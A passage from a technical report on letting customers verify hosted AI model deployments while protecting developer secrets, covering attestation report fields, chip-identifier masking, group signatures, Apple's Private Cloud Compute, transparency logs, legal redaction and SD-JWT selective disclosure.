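| FAMILY_ID, IMAGE_ID, GUEST_SVN | Two labels and a security version number for the guest | Product and version, if the labels are readable |
| POLICY | Security settings that the guest requires | How cautious the developer is |
| ID_KEY_DIGEST, AUTHOR_KEY_DIGEST | Hashes of the public keys that vouch for the guest | Which guests come from the same developer |
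| HOST_DATA | 32 bytes set by the operator at launch | Often a hash of a configuration file |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes set by the guest, such as a nonce | Whatever the guest puts there |
| REPORT_ID, REPORT_ID_MA | Identifiers of the running guest and of its migration agent | Which sessions used the same virtual machine |
| CHIP_ID | Identifier unique to the chip | Which guests ran on the same chip |
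| Processor family, model and stepping | Hardware version | The generation of server |
| CURRENT_TCB, COMMITTED_TCB, REPORTED_TCB, LAUNCH_TCB, with build numbers | Firmware security versions | Patch level and update history |
| PLATFORM_INFO | Hardware features and fixes that are switched on | Known weaknesses that remain open |
| VMPL, SIGNING_KEY | Privilege level of the request and type of signing key | Little |

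The report contains four versions of the TCB, each with its own use. If LAUNCH_TCB is lower than CURRENT_TCB, the guest has been running since before the last security update. If COMMITTED_TCB is lower than CURRENT_TCB, the operator is trying out new firmware and can still roll back. PLATFORM_INFO includes a bit that shows whether the machine has completed a check for overlapping memory addresses, which AMD introduced as a fix for CVE-2024-21944. The hospital has good reason to want that bit, since it is about to send patient notes to the machine, but an attacker could also use it to identify machines that haven't completed the check.

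FAMILY_ID and IMAGE_ID appear in the report unhashed, so a developer who writes "tern2-clinical" in either one discloses it to every reader. HOST_DATA is a less obvious risk. Imamura explains that a system called Confidential Containers uses it to hold the hash of a policy file, which lists the digests of the application images that the guest may run. MEASUREMENT, the launch hash, then covers only the general software that enforces the policy. It may be the same for every customer of that software and reveals nothing about Tern-2, so the developer needs to protect the policy hash instead. If the policy names only public images and standard settings, a reader could reconstruct the file and check it against the hash.

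CHIP_ID also lets outsiders estimate the size of the fleet, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a competitor opens an account and collects reports from 40 different chips on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, with 10 chips appearing on both days. If the service spreads requests evenly, the estimated total is

40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200 chips.

The competitor could repeat this every month to see how fast the developer is adding servers.

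### Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs

Intel's TDX protects virtual machines in much the same way. An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode produces a separate report, which the verifier checks along with the processor's report. The main fields are as follows.

| Report | Field | Contents | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | MRTD | Hash of the virtual machine's initial memory | When the launch software changes |
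| Intel TDX | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Registers for hashes added during start-up and afterwards | Individual components, with the log |
| Intel TDX | MR_CONFIG_ID and two owner fields | Values set at launch | A policy or an owner, if guessable |
| Intel TDX | TEE_TCB_SVN, MRSEAM | Version and hash of Intel's own module | Patch level |
| Intel TDX | REPORTDATA | 64 bytes from the guest | Whatever the guest puts there |
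| Intel TDX | Certificate chain | Certificate for the platform's key | Which reports come from the same machine |
| NVIDIA GPU | Driver and VBIOS versions | Plain version numbers | Patch level, with no hash to guess |
| NVIDIA GPU | Measurements | Hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings | When those change |
| NVIDIA GPU | Nonce | The verifier's random number | Nothing |
| NVIDIA GPU | Certificate chain | Certificate for the GPU's own key | Which reports come from the same GPU |

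The GPU's measurements cover its firmware and settings, not the weights in its memory. The hospital therefore still depends on the processor's report, and on the software measured in that report, for evidence that the server loaded Tern-2. Adding the GPU report also makes capacity easier to estimate. A server with eight GPUs produces eight device certificates, so a competitor can count the GPUs instead of guessing how many each server has.

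### Masking the chip identifier

AMD lets the cloud operator fill the report's CHIP_ID field with zeros. This setting alone does little to hide the chip's identity, because the firmware normally signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which is unique to the chip. The verifier needs the key's certificate to check the signature, and that certificate contains the hardware ID omitted from the report, according to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). A verifier that downloads the certificate from AMD must include the hardware ID in the URL, so AMD also learns which machine is being checked.

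Withholding the certificate would not stop readers from linking reports, even if a verifier accepted that. AMD signs with ECDSA, and anyone can compute a few candidate public keys from an ECDSA signature and the message it covers:

Q = r⁻¹(sR − zG).

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, z comes from the message's hash, G is a fixed public point on the curve, and R is a point whose first coordinate gives r. If two reports yield the same key Q, the same chip signed both. AMD also offers a setting that prevents the chip's key from being used, but the report then has zeros in place of a signature, so it proves nothing.

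Cloud providers can use a different signing key, which AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes as unique to a provider and a firmware version. AMD derives the key from a secret seed for that provider and encrypts it for each machine. The certificate names the provider instead of the chip. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for reference values, accordingly treats the provider as the identity behind signatures made with this key and the chip as the identity behind the other kind. With this key and a masked CHIP_ID, the hospital can see that a genuine AMD machine at a particular provider signed the report, but can't tell which machine. REPORT_ID still links sessions with the same virtual machine, so the developer has to restart virtual machines from time to time to limit this linking.

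The provider has to enrol with AMD, which holds the seed and receives the ID of every chip that gets a key. The operator also controls the mask, so a developer that rents servers depends on its cloud provider to turn the mask on.

A shared key also makes revocation harder. If someone extracts the key from one server, reports from all of that provider's servers at that firmware version become doubtful. A new firmware version comes with a new key, which AMD could refuse to send to the compromised chip. Chip-specific keys make revocation easier, but a verifier that wants to reject a particular chip must compare hardware IDs itself, which it can't do if the IDs are masked. AMD's revocation list seems unable to single out one chip, because standard lists identify certificates by serial number and AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero.

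### Letting a verifier pass on only a verdict

A simpler way to protect the developer is to have an auditing firm read the report and send the hospital only a signed result, such as "the server holding key K runs a release approved for clinical summaries, checked at 14:05". The hospital sees none of the fields in the tables above. Ounsworth and colleagues recommended coarse results of this kind.

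AWS's key management service already works in a similar way. It compares the registers in an enclave's attestation document with a rule and decrypts the requested data only if they satisfy it. If the gateway can decrypt patient notes only through that service, a successful decryption shows that the registers satisfied the rule.

The hospital has to trust the auditing firm to check honestly, and the developer has to trust it with everything in the report. The firm also has to be online whenever a session needs a new result. Each result needs an expiry date in case the developer withdraws the release. The key K must be new for each session, or customers could use it to link their sessions. Revocation is easy, though, because the firm sees the chip ID and can reject any machine or release it no longer trusts.

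The internet standards on attestation mostly advise this kind of restraint. RFC 9334, the architecture document by Birkholz and colleagues, makes the attester responsible for sending sensitive evidence only to verifiers it trusts. It suggests that an attester can first ask the verifier for an attestation of its own, so Tern-2's server could require proof that the auditing firm's software will discard the report after use. If a protocol doesn't encrypt the evidence, RFC 9334 expects the protocol's designers to document what it discloses and to whom. RFC 9334 sets no binding rules, so it doesn't oblige a developer to hide any particular field.

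RFC 9711 is more specific. It defines the Entity Attestation Token, a general format for signed claims about a device. One such claim is a permanent device identifier, which the standard warns usually doesn't preserve privacy because every party that receives it can recognise the device. The standard suggests using the identifier with only one relying party, or deriving a separate one for each relying party by hashing that party's identity with the main identifier. The second option resembles the per-customer model identifiers of the previous section, with the main identifier serving as the secret key. The standard also suggests leaving out the location claim when the recipient hasn't authenticated itself. A region such as Frankfurt is probably less sensitive than a phone's position, but unauthenticated readers can see it in Tern-2's release record.

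### Group signatures

A *group signature* shows that some member of a group signed a message without showing which one. Here the group consists of genuine chips of a certain type. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) traces the idea to the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip on a computer's motherboard. Its first attestation scheme relied on a third party called a Privacy-CA, which certified a temporary key for each chip. The Privacy-CA could link every temporary key to its chip, and the resulting privacy concerns led to a scheme called *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (DAA).

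In direct anonymous attestation (DAA), the chip contacts an issuer once. The issuer checks that the chip is genuine and signs a secret number f stored in the chip, without seeing f. The chip then signs each report with a zero-knowledge proof that it holds an issuer's signature on some f. A verifier needs only the issuer's public key to check the proof, and neither the verifier nor the issuer can tell which chip made it.

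The chip also attaches a pseudonym to each signature,

N = ζᶠ,

where ζ (zeta) is an element of a mathematical group. If the chip picks ζ at random each time, nobody can link two of its signatures. If it derives ζ from the verifier's name, the same chip always gives that verifier the same N. The hospital could then recognise a returning server, but couldn't match its records with the bank's.

Revocation depends on the pseudonym. If an attacker extracts f from a chip and publishes it, a verifier can compute ζᶠ for each incoming signature and reject any that match. This doesn't work while the attacker keeps f secret. Intel's version, *Enhanced Privacy ID* (EPID), adds a second method. A verifier can put a suspect signature on a list, and every chip must then prove that its own key didn't produce any signature listed. This excludes the suspect chip without identifying it, but each entry makes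 every later report slower to produce and check.

Intel used EPID for SGX, its older technology for protecting parts of a program. Sfyrakis and Gross describe the result as a closed ecosystem under Intel's control, and they find privacy-preserving schemes for the Trusted Platform Module complex and hard to deploy in large networks. Intel has since moved to ordinary signatures with a certificate for each machine, including for TDX, so a developer that chooses TDX today doesn't get EPID's protection. AMD's provider key offers a cruder version, because all machines in the group share one secret and a verifier can't exclude one of them by its signature.

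Group signatures such as EPID's hide only the signer's identity. The signed report still contains the software hashes and firmware version, so the verifier can recognise a server if no other server runs the same combination.

### Proving that a valid report exists

A zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary report could hide the other fields as well. Tern-2's developer would keep the report private and prove that it holds a report and a certificate chain for which all of the following are true:

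- the chain leads to AMD's root key, and the last key in it signed the report;
- the report contains the hospital's nonce and a hash of the session's encryption key;
- the launch hash is one of the values under a published Merkle root of approved releases;
- the firmware version is at least a stated minimum.

The hospital would see the root key, the nonce, the session key, the Merkle root and the minimum version. The chip, the exact release and the exact firmware version would stay hidden. An auditing firm would need to see the report to give a verdict, but the developer could make this proof without showing the report to anyone. AMD would not have to change its hardware, because the chip already produces the report used in the proof.

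The nonce has to be part of the statement, or the developer could reuse an old proof after switching to another model. A small set of approved releases does little to hide which one the developer is running, but a large set is likely to include old releases with known problems. To withdraw a release, somebody has to publish a new root, and hospitals have to reject proofs that use the old one.

The main drawback is the computation required. AMD's reports use SHA-384 and ECDSA over a 384-bit curve, which chip makers chose because ordinary processors handle them well. Most proof systems do arithmetic with different numbers, so they have to break each operation into many small steps. An ordinary processor can check a chain of several signatures in milliseconds, but proving that check can take far longer, depending on the proof system and the machine. This is probably acceptable once per session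 but not for every answer. The proof is still far smaller than a proof of the model's own computation, because its length doesn't depend on the number of weights.

The proof also has to cover revocation. The hospital can publish a list of chips it rejects, and the developer proves that the hidden hardware ID isn't on it. This works for chips already known to have a problem. But if the hospital later learns that one of its sessions ran on a compromised chip, it can't identify the session from its records unless someone kept the original reports.

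## Checking a hidden service against a public log: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In the previous section, the hospital's verifier had to obtain a reference value and compare it with a hardware report. Apple makes its customers' phones do this automatically. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server side of Apple Intelligence, the AI features of iPhones, iPads and Macs. It handles requests that are too demanding for the model on the device. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the system, explains that a device sends data only to servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log.

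Apple designed PCC to protect users' data, even from Apple. It is also the best-known case of a company letting outsiders check a service while keeping the model private.

### One request from phone to server and back

For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone. They found that summarising an email uses PCC, while proofreading a text happens on the device. A request for a summary works roughly as follows.

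1. The phone shows Apple's identity service that it is allowed to use PCC and receives a long-lived token.
2. Through a relay run by another company, the phone exchanges that token for a batch of one-time tokens.
3. A load balancer offers the phone a small set of servers that are probably free.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurement with the public log. It encrypts the request and gives the decryption key only to servers that pass.
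5. The request travels through the relay, which sees the phone's internet address but can't read the contents. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token without seeing the address.
6. The server decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and sends back the reply. It then deletes the request.

The phone doesn't have to check every machine itself. Apple's security guide has a chapter on "transitive trust", in which one server validates another's attestation for the phone, according to a copy of the guide's 2026 contents page kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents.

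The tokens rely on blind signatures, which let Apple sign a token without seeing it. In simplified form, the phone picks a token m and a random number r, and sends mrᵉ, where e is Apple's public exponent. Apple raises this to its secret exponent d and returns

(mrᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈr,

with all arithmetic modulo a large public number. The phone divides by r and has mᵈ, a valid signature on m. When the phone later spends the token, Apple can verify the signature but can't match it to the earlier request.

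The running service checked tokens less strictly than Apple's documents describe. Dittmar and colleagues reused a one-time token between two and five times before it stopped working. They also overwrote the signature on the long-lived token with zeros, and the server still accepted it. Apple's published source code contains a check for that signature, but the check apparently wasn't switched on. An attacker would still need valid one-time tokens, so the service wasn't open to everyone, but this shows that reading the source code is a poor substitute for testing the service.

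### What Apple publishes and what it withholds

Each server has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that also protects keys on iPhones. Apple signs a list of the code that may run on a server and approves the list for that machine. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can change it while the server is running. The attestation covers all the code on the list.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the material available to outsiders, including a virtual machine that runs the server software on a Mac.

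| Item | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| Measurements | Those of all production code, in the public log |
| Software images | Every production build, up to 90 days after its log entry |
| Start-up and Secure Enclave firmware | Unencrypted copies |
| Source code | Some security-critical parts, under a limited-use licence |
| Research tools | Programs to check the log, download releases, and run and modify them |
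| Models | Demonstration models |
| Production weights | Withheld |
| Full source code | Withheld |

A researcher can download an image, compute its measurement and find that value in the log, without having to trust Apple about which image the measurement represents. Apple also pays people who report flaws, up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks.

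The weakest part of the check is matching the image to the source. Dittmar and colleagues point out that PCC has no *reproducible builds*, meaning outsiders can't compile the source and get exactly the same file as Apple. Apple also strips out symbols, the names programmers give to functions, which makes the images harder to read. Experts can still work out what an image does, but it takes much longer than reading source code.

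### Can outsiders tell one set of weights from another?

Apple promises to log the measurements of all code. For the weights, it promises instead that model files get the same integrity protection as its operating system's system volume. That protection relies on a signed Merkle tree root computed over the volume's contents, which lets a server detect an altered file but does not let outsiders recognise the weights.

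Even with a logged digest of the weights, researchers could tell only when the weights changed, because they don't have the production weights to hash. It is also unclear whether Apple needs a new software image to change the model. The contents page that ConductAtlas copied mentions "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour between restarts. If weights or adapters can arrive that way, Apple could change the model without changing the logged software.

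The model names are easier to see. Dittmar and colleagues found that the request inside the phone specifies a model, an adapter and a tokenizer, and they chose a model called `instruct_server_v1.base`. Apple can put different weights behind the same name, as with Cursor's identifier. Apple's load balancers can also read some of the information needed to choose a model, because it travels outside the encrypted part of the request.

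That leaves the model's behaviour. Dittmar and colleagues ran tests from December 2025 to early March 2026, repeated some of the questions and got the same results. They concluded that the model hadn't changed, even though Apple had announced a new one in January. How convincing this is depends on the number of repeated questions. If a new model would answer a fraction p of them differently, and the old one always answers the same way, then n questions reveal the change with probability

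1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

About 300 questions give a 95% chance of noticing if p is 1%, and about 3,000 if p is 0.1%. Apple cut off an access token after roughly 1,000 requests in a day, and sometimes disabled one for a month or more after only 400 consecutive requests a day, so the researchers had to collect access tokens from several devices. Testing has since become easier, because Apple now lets app developers use PCC without an API key or a per-token charge, according to *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute* (2026). Requests are still limited, though, because they count against each user's iCloud account.

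PCC's privacy features also help auditors, because a provider that can't tell who is asking can't easily serve them a better model than everyone else gets. It could still look for well-known test questions in the text of requests.

None of this establishes that Apple serves the model it tested. Dittmar and colleagues ran MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, giving the model five worked examples first, as Apple had done in 2024, and got lower scores than Apple had reported. One possible explanation they give is that Apple serves a different model, though they think differences in configuration matter most. Unlike the software log, signed test results tied to a digest of the weights could settle whether the model Apple serves is the one it tested.

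### A log entry as a release status

In PCC, a log entry serves as a release status, and customers' devices enforce it by not sending anything to a software image that isn't in the log. The entry shows that Apple approved the software for production. It doesn't show that the software passed a particular test, and being in the log doesn't by itself show that the approval is still in force.

An append-only log makes it awkward to withdraw an image. Suppose Tern-2's developer logs image A on 1 March, discovers a flaw on 10 March and logs image B. Image A stays in the log, so a client that checks only for membership will accept both.

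Expiry dates are again the easiest fix. If each approval lasts 30 days, clients stop accepting A by the end of March. Logging a withdrawal notice is faster, but then every client needs a recent copy of the log's root and proof that the log contains no notice for A. In an ordinary Merkle tree, proving that something is missing means showing all the leaves. If the leaves are sorted by release, it is enough to show the two neighbouring leaves on either side of where A's notice would be. Apple can presumably retire old software by no longer approving it for its servers.

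Everyone also has to see the same log. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2024), a draft about logs of users' encryption keys, points out that an operator who hides entries from some readers permanently splits the log into different versions, which readers can detect by comparing what they see. The 2026 draft adds that the service operator usually runs all or part of the log.

A shared log doesn't guarantee that every customer gets the same software, either. If fifty images are valid at once, Tern-2's developer could route the hospital's requests to the worst one, and the hospital's check would still pass. Apple makes such targeting difficult by hiding the user's identity from the load balancer. A company selling to hospitals normally knows which customer sent each request, so it would have to keep the number of valid images small or let customers compare the measurements they receive.

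### What the timing of entries gives away

The log has to list a release before customers can use it, so it gives competitors advance notice. Website certificates have a similar problem, because the logs that record them publish the site names in each one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021), the standard for those logs, includes a section on leakage of such names. A developer who registered a site named after an unannounced customer could reveal the deal before either side was ready.

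Software measurements contain no names, but the timing of new entries is informative. Suppose a service averages one new entry every 14 days, and three appear within four days. If entries came at random, the chance of three or more in a given four-day period would be only about 0.3%, so an observer might suspect an urgent fix. A long gap followed by a burst of entries just before a product event would suggest a new feature.

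Apple also publishes the image within 90 days of the entry, or when the relevant software update comes out, if that is sooner. Readers can then compare it with the previous image to see which programs changed. The delay gives Apple time to replace flawed software before attackers can find the fix and work backwards to the flaw, but it also lets phones accept an image for weeks before independent researchers have seen it.

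Adding dummy entries to the log on a fixed schedule, such as every Monday, would hide the timing of real releases. If the developer has promised to publish every image, a random hash won't work as a dummy entry because it would have no image to publish. A harmless rebuild with a new version number would work. Urgent fixes would still have to wait until Monday or break the pattern, and a developer handling patient notes should break it.

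### Who vouches for the servers

The phone's check depends on the key that signs the attestation. If Apple signed a false attestation containing a logged measurement, the phone would accept it. *PCC* (2024), a commentary on the launch by the security firm Trail of Bits, concluded that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the signing keys.

Apple addresses this mostly through procedure. It photographs the components of each server at high resolution, seals the server and checks it again at the data centre before issuing a certificate. An outside observer monitors the process. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over this provisioning, which makes a false certificate less likely but doesn't test the model.

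In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. This partly answers Trail of Bits' objection, because Apple alone can no longer produce all the necessary signatures. Apple still decides which software its devices trust, and it said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer preview.

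The extension also has an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, intended to expose tampering in the supply chain. If outsiders can read individual entries, they can count the machines rather than estimate the fleet's size from a sample of chip identifiers.

Google Cloud says that it and Apple developed an open-source host stack for the extension, so more of the system's source code should be public. Apple also promises to publish all the binaries, but it does not promise to publish the weights, which now draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini models.

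### Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing

Google's own service, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models for features on its Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the company publishes digests of its server applications in a ledger before the applications handle traffic. Google's systems check the servers against internal reference values and give a secret key to those that pass. The phone then talks only to servers that can show they control the key. Outsiders can see the published digests, but Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence only in later releases.

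NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days reviewing the system for Google. Its ten consultants examined the architecture, the model-serving component and the platform for Google's AI chips, but not the underlying AMD platform or the phone apps. According to OffSeq's *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'*, the consultants found that timing differences in the relay could in theory identify users, although background noise and the number of users reduced the risk. They also found attestation flaws that could interrupt the service or allow attacks on the protocol.

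Meta's Private Processing provides AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries. In the design Meta announced in 2025, the phone checks the server's measurement against a ledger kept by a third party. This makes it harder for Meta to show different logs to different people without the third party's help. NCC Group published a review of the message-summary service the same year.

| | Apple PCC | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
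|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the log | Apple | Google | A third party |
| What outsiders can inspect | Measurements, images, some source code and a test environment | Digests of server applications; auditors also saw source code | Digests of server software |
| Weights | Protected against tampering; researchers get demonstration models | Gemini models, with no public digest known | No public digest known |
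| Published outside reviews | Dittmar and colleagues found lax token checks and unchanged model behaviour | NCC Group found a timing leak and attestation flaws, according to OffSeq | NCC Group reviewed message summaries |

Apple gives outsiders by far the most to examine, but Meta's arrangement for the log is better. None of the three offers a developer in Tern-2's position a public record that identifies the weights.

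### The Code Transparency Service

The Code Transparency Service, which Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues proposed in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (2023), is a more general version of Apple's log. It returns receipts for signed claims. According to Imamura, it also accepts claims about policies and deployed software, and doesn't prescribe a claim's contents. For Tern-2's inference server, the process might look like this.

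1. The developer signs a claim giving the digest of a source release.
2. A build service signs a claim that this source produced an image with measurement M.
3. A security firm signs a claim that it reviewed the same source.
4. The transparency service adds each claim to its public ledger and returns a receipt.
5. The server sends the hospital its attestation, the claims and the receipts. The hospital checks that the measurement is M and that the claims refer to the same source.

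A receipt can be a signed Merkle root and the hashes that connect a claim to it. In a ledger of a million claims, those hashes total about 640 bytes. The hospital can check the receipt without contacting the ledger, so the operator doesn't learn which customer is checking which product.

This shows more of what happened before a release than Apple's log does. The hospital can require a review by a firm it trusts, and if the review turns out to be false, the firm can't deny having signed it. But competitors can also follow the process, which is a disadvantage for the developer. A build claim on 1 March, a review on 20 March and a deployment on 25 March reveal how long the developer takes to ship a release and who reviews its code. Two more reviews of the same source might suggest that the first one found problems.

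The developer could log salted commitments to the claims and open them only for the hospital. This hides the reviewer's identity and the findings, but not the times of the entries. A receipt also remains valid after the reviewer retracts its claim.

### When the logged software is closed

If the software is closed, the log shows that everyone gets the same program, but not what the program does. A thousand customers could compare their measurements and find that they all match, even if the program secretly stored patient notes.

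This uniformity still has some value because a developer that wants to spy on one hospital must either put the spying code in the release that everyone gets or add a separate entry to the log. Both are riskier than quietly changing one server. But the risk is small if nobody outside the company can examine the software, since an extra hash looks like any other update.

Apple reduces this problem by publishing its software images. Tern-2's developer could also publish the image of its inference server, preferably built reproducibly from open-source software. It can't publish the weights, and the hospital wouldn't learn much about the model's safety from reading 144 gigabytes of numbers.

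The developer could instead log a salted commitment to the weights, which only the hospital's auditor could compare with the tested version. To learn anything about how the weights behave, the hospital would still need a test result attached to that commitment.

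## Showing some fields of a release record: legal redaction and SD-JWT

A test result usually appears in a longer document, next to details that the developer would rather keep private. Lawmakers have so far mostly handled this problem in safety reports by letting companies black out the sensitive parts.

### What the law lets a developer black out

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Tern-2's record lists 4.3 × 10²³, less than a two-hundredth of that, so the law would almost certainly not apply to it. Tern-2's developer could still use the law's approach to redaction.

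*California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. A large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. None of these items identifies the weights. A large developer also sets its own rule for when a change to a model requires a new report.

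The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute doesn't require the developer to send that information to anyone, though the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have given the attorney general access to a developer's unredacted safety protocol, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

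The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, repeats California's grounds for redaction almost word for word, along with the duty to justify redactions and the five-year retention period. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House* (2026) explains that under the stricter original version, a developer would have had to keep the unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Neither current law specifies when the five years begin. If they run from publication, a developer could discard the full text of a 2027 report in 2032 while still selling the model.

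In the European Union, more of the information goes to a regulator. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* describes separate duties towards the AI Office (the Commission's regulator for these models) and towards companies that build products on a model. Under the safety chapter, developers of the few most advanced models give the AI Office a full report and the public a summary, which can leave out commercial secrets. The Commission's powers to demand information or access to a model, or to order a recall, apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*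 (2025).

### Why a redacted text is weak evidence

A member of the public can't check that a redacted report matches the full one. Suppose Tern-2 scored 88.9% on the safety test, below the pass mark of 90%, and the developer published a report with the score blacked out. If investigators asked for the full text a year later, the developer could fill the gap with 91.4%, and the published version would still match. Europe's approach makes this substitution harder because the AI Office receives its copy early, but the hospital still can't compare the two texts.

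The developer could prevent later changes by publishing a salted hash of the full report along with the redacted version. To prove one field without revealing the full report, though, it needs a separate hash for each field.

### A release record in SD-JWT

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines SD-JWT, a standard format for showing only some fields of a signed record. JSON is a common text format for names and values, and a JSON Web Token is a signed piece of JSON, often used to carry a user's identity when they log in to a website. Besides the verifier, the standard has an *issuer*, who signs the record, and a *holder*, who keeps it and decides what to show. For Tern-2, let an auditing firm be the issuer, the developer the holder and the hospital the verifier.

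1. For each of the ten fields, the firm draws a new 128-bit salt. It joins the salt, the field's name and its value, and encodes them as one string, which the standard calls a *Disclosure*.
2. It hashes each string:

   digest = SHA-256(encode(salt, name, value)).

3. It puts the ten digests in an order that doesn't depend on the original one, adds its own name and an expiry date in plain text, and signs the result.
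4. It sends the developer the signed list and all ten Disclosures.
5. The developer sends the hospital the signed list and only two Disclosures, for the test score and the status.
6. The hospital checks the firm's signature, hashes the two strings and looks for both digests in the list.

The hospital then has something like this (the digests are invented).

| Digest in the signed list | What the hospital receives | What it learns |
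|---|---|---|
| 4b81… | Salt, "test score", "91.4%" | The score |
| e07a… | Salt, "status", "approved for clinical summaries" | The approval |
| 1c5d…, 92f6… and six more | Nothing | That there are up to eight other fields |

If the developer changed 88.9% to 91.4% after the firm had signed, the new string would have a different digest, which the hospital wouldn't find in the list. The salts stop the hospital from guessing the other eight values. It doesn't see their names either, so it can't tell that one of them concerns a base model.

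The hash covers the encoded string exactly as the firm wrote it, so the two sides don't have to agree on spacing or on whether to write 91.4 or 91.40. Such differences often cause trouble when two programs hash the same data.

The same method would work for a redacted legal report. The developer could publish a digest next to each blacked-out passage, with the reason for the redaction, and keep the salts with the full text. An investigator could check the retained text against the digests. SB 53 doesn't require this. A law that did would also have to require developers to keep the salts. Otherwise a developer could discard the salt for an embarrassing passage, and nobody could prove what the passage contained.

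Nothing so far connects the record to the server that answers the hospital. SD-JWT's optional *key binding* feature can help. The firm puts a public key in the record, and whoever shows the record must use the matching private key to sign a nonce, the intended verifier's name and a hash of everything they are sending. Normally this proves that a credential belongs to the person using it. Here, before adding the key, the firm could use a hardware report to check that the private key exists only inside a protected server whose software loads only the approved weights. The signature would then come from the machine that runs Tern-2.

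Key binding also stops a reseller from removing a field unnoticed before the record reaches the hospital. It doesn't stop the hospital from passing the score to a competitor, who can read it and check the firm's signature, which makes the leak more damaging than a rumour. Fett and colleagues therefore tell verifiers and issuers not to keep signed records or Disclosures, except for needs such as legal audits. A release record probably falls under that exception, because otherwise only the developer would have a copy.

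*SPICE SD-CWT* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to a compact binary format. Hardware attestation tokens can also use this format, so a device maker could in principle allow fields such as firmware versions to be hidden.

### Decoy hashes

The number of digests can reveal information. Suppose Tern-2's records have ten fields for customers with their own adapter and nine for everyone else. A reader who counts ten digests knows that this customer has its own adapter.

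The firm can hide the count by adding *decoy* digests, which are hashes of random numbers and work like the dummy leaves in a Merkle tree. Each decoy adds only 43 characters, so bringing every record up to sixteen digests adds little to its length. Fett and colleagues recommend decoys especially for fields that appear only under some condition, as the adapter does.

Decoys make a full inspection harder, though. Suppose a regulator asks for the whole record and receives ten Disclosures, but six digests match none of them. The developer can say that all six are decoys, but a digest whose Disclosure was held back would look the same. The standard gives the holder no way to prove that a digest is a decoy. The developer could resolve this by telling the regulator how many real fields it signed, or by keeping the random numbers used to make the decoys and handing them over.

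Field names can also reveal information if the firm groups fields carelessly. A visible heading called "customer adapter" reveals that an adapter exists, even if its contents are hidden. The firm can hide the heading too, using the standard's recursive Disclosures. For example, it could salt and hash each of the six training settings, put the six digests under "training settings", and then salt and hash the whole group. To show the learning rate, the firm would first have to open the group, so the reader would learn that there are five other settings but not what they are.

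### How two readers can link a record

The signed list is the same every time the developer shows the record, so two readers who compare their copies can see that they match, even if the developer showed them no fields. They can also combine what they learned. Suppose an insurer considering a policy for the developer sees only Tern-2's training compute, while the hospital sees only the score and the status. If they compare signatures, the insurer learns which hospital runs the model with that training compute.

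The usual remedy is to sign many copies, each with new salts and a new key for key binding, so that the digests and signatures all differ. The firm also has to round or vary the dates, because copies signed at the same second would be easy to match. A developer that shows its record to 200 readers a day for 30 days needs 6,000 copies, which take up only 12 megabytes at two kilobytes each.

If a reader passes its copy back to the firm that signed it, the firm can still look up which batch the copy came from. Fett and colleagues state that no method based on salted hashes can prevent this when the verifier cooperates with the issuer. Such cooperation could happen with AI models, because an auditing firm might well have both the developer and the hospital as clients.

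The signer's name can also reveal information. The standard gives the example of a cancer research institute that issues only records from a cancer registry, so holding one reveals the diagnosis. Similarly, if the firm certifies only medical models, its signature reveals that Tern-2 is a medical model.

### BBS signatures

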